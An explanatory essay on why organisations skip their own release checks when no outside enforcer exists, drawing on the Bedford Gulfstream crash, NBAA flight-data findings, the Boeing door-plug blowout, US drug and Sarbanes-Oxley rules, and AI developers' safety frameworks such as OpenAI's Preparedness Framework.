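# Why internal release checks are skipped without external enforcement

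## What a release check is and how it can be skipped

Before takeoff, pilots move the control column and pedals as far as they will go in every direction to make sure nothing is jamming the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The check takes well under a minute and almost never reveals a problem. A crew that skips it will nearly always have an ordinary flight, and nobody outside the cockpit will know.

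The pilots' routine is a release check: a test, inspection or checklist that a product or operation should pass before it goes ahead. Factories, laboratories, accounting departments and AI companies have them too. Skipping a check means going ahead without properly applying it, whether someone leaves it out, rushes it, fakes the record, overrules the result or moves the pass mark.

A waiver is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to release despite a missing or failed check. A gate removes that choice by making release physically or legally impossible until the check is complete, as when only the testing laboratory can unlock the warehouse door. An outside enforcer is a party that does not answer to the releasing organisation, can find a skipped check and can impose consequences for it. A company's own safety department is not an outside enforcer because it answers to the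 company's managers. A critic at a university usually isn't one either, because the critic cannot see the records. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors may well find a skipped check, but they are outside enforcers only if they can also impose consequences on the company for it.

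### Five forms of skipping

A check can fail to do its work in five ways:

- Someone omits it. A crew takes off without moving the controls.
- Someone cuts it short. A laboratory whose procedure calls for twenty tablets tests five.
- Someone records it without doing it. An inspector signs for a row of rivets that nobody has looked at.
- A superior waives it. A plant manager ships a batch while the test results are still outstanding.
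- Someone redefines it so that the product passes. After a batch fails, the company widens the acceptable range and approves the same batch.

Omitting, shortening or faking a check normally breaks a rule, so the people responsible have a reason to hide it. Waivers and redefinitions can be open, signed and lawful, and some exceptions are sensible. For example, US drug rules let makers of radioactive drugs that decay within hours release a batch before its sterility test is complete, because the test takes days. The makers must still finish the test as soon as possible. The regulator made this exception in advance and for a whole class of products, unlike a manager who waives a check on the evening of a deadline.

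Deciding whether a changed check has been skipped takes some judgement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A shorter review amounts to skipping only if it misses what the longer one would have found, and automated tests can save time without missing anything. Redefined checks are similarly hard to judge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and releasing models that might cause severe harm, dropped the Low and Medium risk levels of an earlier version and kept High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the lower levels as a help in comparing models, but grants that everyone had agreed to the release of Medium-risk models anyway, so dropping these levels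 lets no additional models through. The same revision also removed persuasion, a model's power to sway people, from the list of tracked capabilities, and OpenAI now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. This change comes closer to skipping a check by redefining it, because a persuasive model faces one check fewer. It would be skipping if OpenAI then released a model that the old rule would have stopped.

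### Four release systems

Aviation has checks during manufacture and before each flight. Before a flight, the crew works through a checklist, typically with one pilot reading out the items and the other answering. The captain then decides whether to go, with no inspector present. In the factory, inspectors examine the aircraft as mechanics assemble it and sign for finished work. An airliner also needs an airworthiness certificate, the document that makes it legal to fly, before it can enter service. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees. They make findings on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them.

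Before a drug maker releases a batch, a laboratory tests it and a separate department decides whether to approve it. The US rules are in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 211.22 requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Under section 211.165, a laboratory must confirm before release that each batch meets its specification, including the identity and strength of every active ingredient. The batch stays in quarantine until the quality unit has reviewed the production records and released it. The company must reject a batch that fails, but may reprocess the material, which then has to meet the same standards. Staff must document laboratory work as they do it, and authorised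 inspectors may see and copy the records. The industry uses the term "data integrity" for the requirement that such records be complete, original and true. The quality unit is part of the manufacturer, so outside enforcement falls to bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sends the inspectors.

In company accounting, the product is the annual report, and the checks are the routines that keep error and fraud out of it, such as a second signature on large payments or a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. Accountants call these routines internal controls. The U.S. Congress's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, sets three requirements related to these controls. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. Section 404(a), codified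 in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*, requires management to report annually on the company's controls. Section 404(b) requires an attestation, which is an outside auditor's signed opinion on whether the controls work. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the attestation requirement does not apply to "emerging growth companies", a class of newly listed firms, or to companies below the size at which they become "accelerated filers".

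The exempt group has been growing. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, freed certain low-revenue companies from attestation, though they must still maintain controls and have management assess them, according to the Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020). In May 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the requirement only for the top category of companies. It estimates that 26.7% of registrants would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal in its current form, objects that having no attestation would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis. The existing split is useful as evidence because both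 groups of companies have the same duty to keep controls, but only one has to get an outsider's opinion on whether the controls work.

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, nine of which set conditions for halting a release. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Before release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards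 Report describes the planned protections and the remaining risk, and the group recommends release, further testing or stronger protections. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish the findings with each frontier model. They usually appear in the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.

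This framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties. That September, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated a model as Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability. Checks also now apply earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, use by the company's own staff and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. "Going ahead" with an AI model can therefore mean training it further or giving staff access to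 it, as well as launching it publicly.

The drug rules and OpenAI's framework differ on who may release a product that has failed a check. Under the drug rules, a company's managers have no power to ship a failed batch. They also cannot quietly loosen a specification, because the quality unit must approve any change and staff must record and justify every deviation. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". This gives the leadership a written power to waive a check. OpenAI may also redefine a check by lowering its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the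 rival. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updating their frameworks. A developer could therefore waive or redefine a check in this way without breaking its own rules, though these provisions do not show how often that has happened.

### Why skipping is hard to measure

A sound product will be released and work whether or not anyone checked it properly. The paperwork may look the same too, if someone has ticked the box. Outsiders learn of skipped checks mostly from automatic recordings, accidents and inspections. After a Gulfstream jet crashed in 2014, for instance, investigators could tell that its crew had habitually skipped the control check only because an onboard recorder had stored data from earlier flights.

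Accidents alone give almost no idea of how often organisations skip release checks. Suppose organisations skip a check in a share *s* of releases, and a share *f* of products have a fault the check would have caught. If the two are unrelated, skipped checks let a faulty product out in *s* × *f* of all releases. An industry that skips half its checks and has one faulty product in 1,000 will let one out in every 2,000 releases. An industry that skips one check in twenty and has one faulty product in 100 will have the same rate. Someone who sees only the failures cannot tell these industries apart, although the first skips checks ten times as often.

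Inspection findings can also misstate how often companies skip checks. Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, which overstates the ordinary rate, while companies that know an inspection is coming can tidy up first, which lowers it. More inspection also uncovers more skipping, so a regulator that doubles its staff may report more violations even as companies skip less. Known cases can show in detail how skipping happens, but because they are not a random sample, adding more of them does not reveal how common it is or whether enforcement reduces it.

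Better evidence comes from measurements that do not depend on where an enforcer chose to look, such as recorders that run on every flight, trials that assign inspectors at random, and independent retests. The drug rules make some retesting possible by requiring manufacturers to keep a reserve sample of each batch, in most cases until a year after its expiry date. Outsiders have less evidence about AI. The developer writes its own system card, and OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. Outsiders can easily notice that a system card is missing, but it is much harder for them to tell that staff rushed a test.

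### The claim under examination

The claim is that organisations under pressure to release, with no outside enforcer, tend over time to skip some of the checks they have set themselves, and do so more often than comparable organisations that have an enforcer. Researchers could refute it by finding many organisations that kept their checks in full use for years, under real pressure and with no outside enforcer, according to records that staff could not doctor. They could also refute it by showing that an independent measure of skipping did not change after organisations came under an outside enforcer. Because the claim describes a tendency, a single case, whether a conscientious company or a scandal, would not settle it.

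This claim is easily confused with a stronger one, that outside enforcement is always enough to keep checks in use. A single company that kept skipping checks while a regulator supervised it would refute the stronger claim, and there are reasons to doubt it even before finding such a case. False records can deceive an inspector who relies on them, a regulator may depend on the manufacturer's employees, and an auditor is paid by the company being audited. These failures would count against the weaker claim only if organisations with no outside enforcer did just as well.

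## Why people stop doing checks that rarely find anything

People can stop doing a check even when nobody is pushing for an early release. The pilots of the Gulfstream jet that crashed in 2014 skipped the control check before almost every flight, though doing so saved them less than a minute.

### The accident at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV jet was about to take four passengers from Bedford, Massachusetts, to Atlantic City. When a G-IV is parked, a device called a gust lock holds its steering surfaces still so that the wind cannot damage them. The crew should release the lock before starting the engines. If they forget, the control check will reveal the mistake, because the controls will not move.

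The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the crew neither released the lock nor did the check. Its report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), reconstructs the attempted takeoff from the aircraft's recorders. Neither pilot mentioned a checklist in the eleven minutes between boarding and reaching the runway. An interlock meant to prevent takeoff with the lock on stopped the throttles short of their usual position, but the jet could still gather speed. The crew realised what was wrong only when the flying pilot tried to lift the nose. They could have stopped on the pavement if they had aborted within about eleven seconds. They started braking after ten but did not cut the power for another four. The jet ran into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

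One recorder held data from the crew's previous 175 takeoffs in the aircraft. The pilots had not done a complete control check before 98% of them, and the NTSB concluded that they omitted it intentionally and habitually. They knew the procedure, and a contract pilot who had flown with one of them a few times, several years earlier, remembered a complete check before every flight. That crew member may have stopped doing complete checks later, or may have done them only when flying with outsiders. The NTSB had little chance of finding out, because both pilots were dead and for the previous year they had flown the jet only with each other.

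The company's manual required crews to complete every checklist, and a letter from the owners threatened dismissal for ignoring procedures. Federal rules also make checklists compulsory on such flights (Albright, 2016, *Lessons From Bedford, Part 2*). But the chief pilot, whose job included enforcing the manual, was one of the two people in the cockpit. Nobody reviewed the flight data. The company had passed two voluntary safety audits, but the auditor did not watch a flight during the second. The crew therefore had no effective outside enforcer, since nobody else with the power to penalise them could see what they skipped.

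### How often other crews skip the check

The NTSB suspected that other small flight departments had similar habits, but it could find no data. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents companies that use private aircraft, to investigate. NBAA published *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* in 2016. The report covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015.

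Recorders on these aircraft logged the movement of the steering surfaces, so analysts could tell whether crews had done the check. For each surface, they calculated the smallest reading that counted as full movement, allowing for sensor error and differences in control setup. A complete check meant moving every required surface fully in both directions. Crews did not complete the check before 17.66% of flights. They did only part of it before 22,458 flights (15.62%) and made no valid check of any surface before 2,923 (2.03%).

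A partial check is a less serious failure than no check, because the crew fully moved at least one surface. That might well have exposed a lock like the one at Bedford, though it could miss a jam elsewhere. NBAA also found that manufacturers describe the check differently, so some crews may have followed unclear instructions. The 2.03% is therefore a better guide than the 17.66% to how often crews took the risk that led to the deaths at Bedford.

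NBAA's team worked with anonymous data, so it could not ask crews why they had skipped the check. Anonymity was crucial for getting operators to take part, according to the summary published with Mark's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non-Compliance*. The published figures do not show whether a few crews skipped the check constantly or many skipped it occasionally. Werfelman's *Bad Habits* (2016), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, says in its subheading that nearly one-fifth of business pilots "habitually neglected" the check, but NBAA counted flights, not pilots. Only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a flight-data monitoring programme. Operators who choose to monitor their crews are probably more careful than average, so the rest of the industry may skip the check more often.

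The accident changed little. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards, but it had risen to 2.03% by the end of 2015. An unusually high rate of 6.29% in January 2013 had also inflated the earlier average. The share of flights with partial checks did not change significantly. The overall rate of skipped or partial checks was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

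### What experience teaches about a rare fault

Suppose, for illustration, that the controls jam at random before one takeoff in 10,000, and that the check always reveals it. The chance that a pilot gets through *n* takeoffs without finding a jam is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. About 55% of pilots who do the check before each of 6,000 takeoffs would therefore never find a jam.

The check is as useful as it was on the pilot's first day, because the next takeoff carries the same 1-in-10,000 risk of a jam. But the pilot's experience makes the check seem useless. That experience is a poor guide to the risk, because even if jams were five times as common, about one pilot in twenty would still reach 6,000 takeoffs without finding one.

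A pilot who starts skipping the check saves a little effort every time and almost never suffers any harm from it. Under the same assumptions, a crew that skips 175 checks in a row has less than a 2% chance of meeting a jam in that time. Even an observer who followed all 2,923 of NBAA's flights with no check would have about a 75% chance of seeing no jam. Hospital staff have a similar problem with hand-washing, because they can seldom trace an infection to one missed wash.

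NTSB investigator William Bramble gave much the same explanation for the Bedford crew's behaviour. He said that crews who do routine checks for years without finding a problem may come to see the checks as less important, according to AVweb's *NTSB: G-IV Crash Was Preventable*. The NTSB calls the resulting gap between the written procedure and normal practice "procedural drift".

The arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, since crews completed the check before 82% of the flights in NBAA's data. The NTSB thinks colleagues make a difference. Large airlines often pair pilots who have never met, so they need to follow the standard procedure to work together. Two pilots who fly only with each other can drop a check without anyone else there to find it odd.

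### Forgetting and choosing

Many people who miss a check never decide to skip it. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a study for NASA, Dismukes and Berman (2010) investigated why checklists fail on ordinary airline flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however trivial. Of the 899 departures he noted, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions), and 314 involved the main tasks of operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems.

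That comes to 15 per flight, but crews had a great many chances to slip. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews went wrong in well under 1% of opportunities. They sorted the checklist departures into six types and suggested likely causes, which they describe as somewhat speculative:

| What the pilots did | Cases | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
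| Used the checklist to do the tasks, when it was meant to confirm them afterwards | 48 | Time pressure, or a checklist that repeated the earlier steps |
| Answered without properly looking | 43 | Relying on memory, or seeing what they expected to see |
| Missed an item or handled it incorrectly | 42 | Sometimes an interruption, often no visible cause |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | Poor management of competing tasks |
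| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | A conscious shortcut that familiarity encourages |
| Forgot to call for the checklist | 13 | Distraction and competing demands |

Dismukes and Berman did not divide the total into forgotten and deliberate departures, because they usually could not tell what a pilot had intended. They think most were unwitting, but they cite an earlier study of airline flights by Klinect and colleagues that classed 54% of errors as intentional. In a larger set of observations cited by the NTSB, 49% of more than 20,000 airline flights had at least one intentional departure. These figures are hard to compare, since the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of flights. Pilots may also take fewer deliberate shortcuts when an observer is sitting behind them. Both forgetting and choice seem to be common, but the evidence does not give a reliable ratio.

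Forgetting a check can be just as dangerous as choosing to skip it. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Such lapses do not show a lack of skill. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes attribute them to how memory normally works during familiar routines.

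When faults are rare, the checks that people still carry out also become less reliable. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position thousands of times may "see" it there when it is not. Feedback seldom corrects the error. On the flights Berman observed, crews corrected only 18% of deviations from procedure. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard.

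Two results complicate the idea that experience and familiarity make people less thorough about checks. Pilots in their first year in a particular seat and aircraft type departed from procedure about as often as the others, although many had flown for years in other seats or types. Crews flying together for the first time made more departures than established pairs, at 22.4 per flight against 14.2, but this comparison includes only eight first flights. Mixing crews may prevent shared bad habits but make coordination harder.

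### Normalisation of deviance

The Bedford pilots skipped a check that had probably never shown them a problem. People can also grow used to warning signs they see repeatedly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a rule comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed from it. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

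Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, but the gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers examined the problem after each flight and tried to fix it. Shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

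Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedures. The Bedford pilots omitted a check, whereas by Vaughan's account people at NASA kept doing the reviews and gradually redefined what counted as safe. The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry into the accident, was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known about the danger and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. This disagreement matters for enforcement because the threat of a penalty might deter managers who knowingly gamble, but it has much less effect on people who believe they are acting safely.

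A common objection to Vaughan's idea is that it describes a pattern after an accident but can't be used to predict which tolerated departures from the rules will lead to one, or when. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will almost always find departures that people had tolerated, but Dismukes and Berman found very similar ones on flights that landed safely. People are also sometimes right to relax a rule, because they have investigated an oddity and found it harmless.

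Insulating foam had come off on many shuttle flights, and NASA had grown comfortable with it, before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing in 2003. This appears to match what Vaughan's concept would predict, and a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applied the concept to both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. But Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it is not an independent test. A better test, which NBAA's anonymous figures don't allow, would be to follow the same crews for years and see whether they skip a check more often as uneventful flights accumulate, then return to it after it finds a fault.

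### Where an enforcer could help

An outside enforcer could help most with deliberate skipping, because it could give people feedback far more often than rare faults do. If a regulator reviewed the recorder data from one flight in 100, chosen at random, a crew that skipped the check 175 times would have about an 83% chance of being caught at least once, but less than a 2% chance of encountering the jam in the earlier example. The NTSB considers it relatively simple to find the control check in flight data. However, operators might stop volunteering data that a regulator could use against them, so the regulator would probably have to make recording and access compulsory. Occasional test flights are a weaker substitute. Albright, who has worked as a flight examiner, warns that habitual skippers are good at performing for an examiner.

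Feedback can also come without a penalty. In 2020, ten volunteers from an association of Citation jet pilots fitted their aircraft with recording equipment and received an email about their flying within minutes of landing. Business Aviation Insider (2023) reports that the association later launched a full programme, and that one pilot called the emails a powerful motivator. But volunteers are likely to be keen already, and the article gives no figures on whether they skipped fewer checks.

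Penalties will do little for a pilot who believes that the switch is in the right position. For such errors, Dismukes and Berman recommend better design and training. Designers can split up checklist items that cover several controls, and electronic checklists can sense whether a crew has set some of the controls correctly. Airlines can move checklists away from moments when interruptions are common. Trainers can plant unexpected faults in simulator sessions so that pilots see a check find one. An enforcer could require these measures, but they would work by making errors easier to avoid or notice.

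Normalised deviance is harder for an enforcer to deal with. If Vaughan is right about Challenger, an inspector who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures would have found little wrong. The inspector would also have needed to examine the O-ring evidence independently and have the power to stop the launch even when NASA's managers considered the risk acceptable.

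## Why managers release before the checks are done

The Bedford pilots saved less than a minute by skipping their check, but a check in a factory can delay a delivery for days. The person who decides whether to wait is often a manager with a deadline, who may fully understand the risk and still have reasons to release the product.

### What waiting costs

The delay from finishing a check is certain and immediate. A late aircraft or drug batch shows up in the week's figures, and everyone knows who held it back. The harm that the check might prevent is uncertain and may be years away, when the manager may have another job. Much of that harm would also fall on other people, such as passengers or patients. And when faults are rare, a manager who insists on the check will nearly always have delayed a sound product.

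Suppose a check costs a company *c*, including the cost of any delay, and has probability *p* of catching a fault in the product. If releasing the faulty product would cost the company itself *H*, through lawsuits and lost orders for example, then skipping the check costs it *pH* on average. A company that cares only about money will therefore do the check unprompted only if *c* < *pH*.

Suppose the check costs $2 million, the chance of a fault is 1%, and the company would lose $50 million if it released a faulty product. Skipping the check carries an expected loss of $500,000, so it saves the company $1.5 million on average. The check would pay for itself only if the chance of a fault were above 4% or the loss from a faulty release were above $200 million.

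The company's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. Suppose the fault would do $500 million of damage and the company would bear only a tenth of it. The $2 million check is well worth doing because it prevents $5 million of expected damage, but the company loses money on it because only $500,000 of that damage would fall on the company.

A company that finds a fault has to pay to repair the product and perhaps to report the problem. If these costs come to *R*, finding the fault saves the company only *H* − *R*, and the condition becomes *c* < *p*(*H* − *R*). With *R* at $10 million, the gap in the example grows to $1.6 million. If *R* is larger than *H*, the company is financially better off not looking, even when the check is free. That could happen if one bad result would force it to recall products it has already sold.

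In practice, managers rarely know *p*, and years without a fault can make it seem smaller than it is. The cost *c* also depends on timing, since inspecting a part costs much more once other parts cover it. And a manager who will be blamed for a delay but will bear little of *H* may skip a check that would have saved the company money.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Four bolts should stop it from sliding upwards out of its fittings. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that all four were already missing when Boeing delivered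 the aircraft, about three months before the accident.

The trouble began on 1 September 2023, when staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, was responsible for fixing them. Five days later, a contract mechanic working for Spirit recorded the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit then declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing's staff rejected them again on 11 September. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept moving down the production line.

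Replacing the rivets required taking out the bolts and opening the plug. Boeing required staff to create a removal record whenever they disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record cancelled the earlier approval and listed the steps for restoring the part, including a final quality sign-off. On 17 September, after the delay had been raised with a director, someone posted a reminder in the factory's tracking system to create the record first. An entry the next morning recorded that a mechanic was opening the plug, but nobody created a removal record.

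Only Boeing's door team could work on plugs, and the one member with experience of opening them was on leave that day and the next. The door manager asked a team lead to open the plug, but the team lead told investigators that he had never opened one and did not have the tools. Investigators never found out who opened it. Someone closed it on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph that staff texted to each other at about 6:39 p.m. shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

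Boeing's system relied on the people doing the work to trigger an inspection of it. There was no record that the plug had been removed, so nothing prompted an inspector to look at it. On 20 September, when wall panels already covered the plug, a quality inspector gave the final sign-off for the work plan that included the rivet repair. She later said that this involved confirming that others had signed off each step, not looking at the aircraft.

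Closing the door plug properly would have cost Boeing little. Its head of quality told an NTSB hearing that a member of the door team could have stayed late to do it, or the factory could have waited until the next day. The blowout led the FAA to ground the 737-9 and limit Boeing's production. *pH* was probably far above *c* for the company as a whole, so Boeing's interests alone do not explain why the inspection never happened. Factory staff had different incentives, because waiting another day would have prolonged a delay that senior managers were already watching. But whoever closed the plug may not have known that it needed bolts. The NTSB found that none of the production staff on duty that evening would have known how to secure it.

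### The role of the schedule

The NTSB did not establish that pressure caused the error. Several production workers told investigators they felt pressure at work, but most did not consider it undue. None said anyone had pressed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few also feared reprisals for raising problems, so some may have held back. The NTSB designed a wider survey of Boeing's staff but dropped it when a seven-week strike intervened, because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess whether workers on the line had faced adverse pressure.

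A Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024 gives more direct evidence. Only 47% responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards", according to *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Some of the other 53% may have been neutral. But Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant", even though the FAA was holding production down at the time. The memo suggests that pressure may have done more damage in earlier years, such as 2018, when Boeing was building up to 52 of the aircraft a month.

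A production target can also weaken checks without anyone telling a mechanic to hurry. Boeing cut 737 production sharply after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and again during the pandemic. It lost many experienced workers. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to restore output, and many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. An executive in charge of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% in a decade. Four of the five door-team members the NTSB interviewed had worked on 737 doors for less than two years.

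Boeing reviewed its readiness before raising production, but the NTSB found that these reviews focused on whether it had the parts and people to build more aircraft. The company never formally assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce. Executives can therefore make skipped checks more likely months in advance, through decisions that are only about hiring and output.

### Warnings before the accident

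Boeing and the FAA had known for years that workers sometimes removed parts without the right records. The instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, 16 regulatory compliance cases involved the instruction, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. Boeing's internal audits repeatedly found unauthorised removals, and employees filed 35 reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024.

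Boeing responded with reminders, training and more revisions. The FAA accepted all of them, but the problem persisted. One executive said each attempt to clarify the instruction had made it more complex. Boeing started a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023 and had not finished it when workers opened the plug three months later.

The FAA's routine audits did little to help. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. The NTSB found that the FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records could not reliably identify recurring problems. The FAA also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case. The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause of the accident. Boeing had an outside enforcer throughout,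 so the case is evidence that external enforcement is not always enough. It doesn't show whether Boeing would have skipped more checks without one.

These warnings should have raised managers' estimates of *p*, but managers would have struggled to judge by how much. A mechanic who doesn't record a removal may still put the part back correctly, and then nobody notices the missing record. After the accident, Boeing searched its files and found 62 earlier times when staff had opened or removed a door plug, all with proper removal records, but a search of records was unlikely to find unrecorded removals. Inspections of 169 other 737-9s found every bolt in place, but Boeing had probably never opened most of their plugs after the fuselages arrived.

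### The 2024 audits and the 2025 penalty

Within days of the blowout, the FAA began a six-week special audit of Boeing's Renton factory and Spirit's factory in Wichita, Kansas. The FAA used about 35 staff and gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one to two weeks. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the resulting 116-page letter, which contains 97 allegations of non-compliance against Boeing and 21 against Spirit. The FAA also conducted "product audits" of particular aspects of production. Boeing failed 33 of 89 and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024), which cites the New York Times.

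The FAA's head said the problems went beyond paperwork, including how staff managed tools and the order in which they did the work. In 23 examples, employees had not followed a process or lacked the skill to do so. The FAA concluded that Boeing was failing to ensure that many workers were competent to do their jobs, which suggests that poor training was at least as much to blame as haste. The jump from 68 alleged violations in a year to 97 in six weeks may only reflect closer scrutiny, but it suggests that the routine audits had missed a good deal.

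On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed to fine Boeing $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of violations of quality procedures at two factories. Boeing had also presented two aircraft for airworthiness certificates when they were not airworthy. The most serious allegation for a system that relies on internal checks was that a Boeing employee pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague, who made findings on the FAA's behalf, had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The employee who applied the pressure was from outside the unit that did this work.

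Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, reports that Boeing paid the full fine in January 2026, but the FAA confirmed this to Reuters, making it public, only in September. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing's safety problems, had already dismissed such fines as a "cost of doing business", though their effect also depends on how likely a company is to be caught. By the time the payment became public, the FAA had relaxed its restrictions. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency announced in July 2026 that Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy. For months before that, the company and government inspectors had alternated weeks and reached similar findings.

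### Who can overrule a check

A company's rules usually set out who may approve a product and who may grant a waiver. A production manager typically cannot sign in place of an inspector, but an executive above both may be able to waive the inspection. Even under US drug rules, where managers cannot ship a batch that the quality unit has rejected, the company's leaders generally decide how many staff the unit has and who leads it. Someone who can legally refuse to approve a product may still worry about the consequences of refusing.

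People with no formal power over the decision can also apply pressure. The FAA did not say whether the employee in the 737 MAX case gave in, but the colleague evidently thought a refusal was open to negotiation. Five years earlier, the FAA (2020) had already accused Boeing managers in South Carolina of putting undue pressure on employees who acted for the agency, or interfering with their work. It proposed penalties of $1.25 million, most of it because Boeing had allegedly structured the programme improperly. Some checks at Boeing were not even formally independent. In parts of its operations in Washington state and Utah, production staff could inspect their own work, and the FAA acknowledged to the Senate subcommittee that this appeared to be a conflict of interest.

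Managers can undermine a check without overruling anybody by letting production continue while a problem is unresolved. At Renton, workers installed the insulation the same day their colleagues found the faulty rivets, although the inspection plan for that area should have been complete first. Workers later installed seats and interior panels elsewhere in the cabin while the repair was pending. Each addition can make it more expensive to stop and reinspect, so an inspector who raises a problem late will meet more resistance than one who raises it early.

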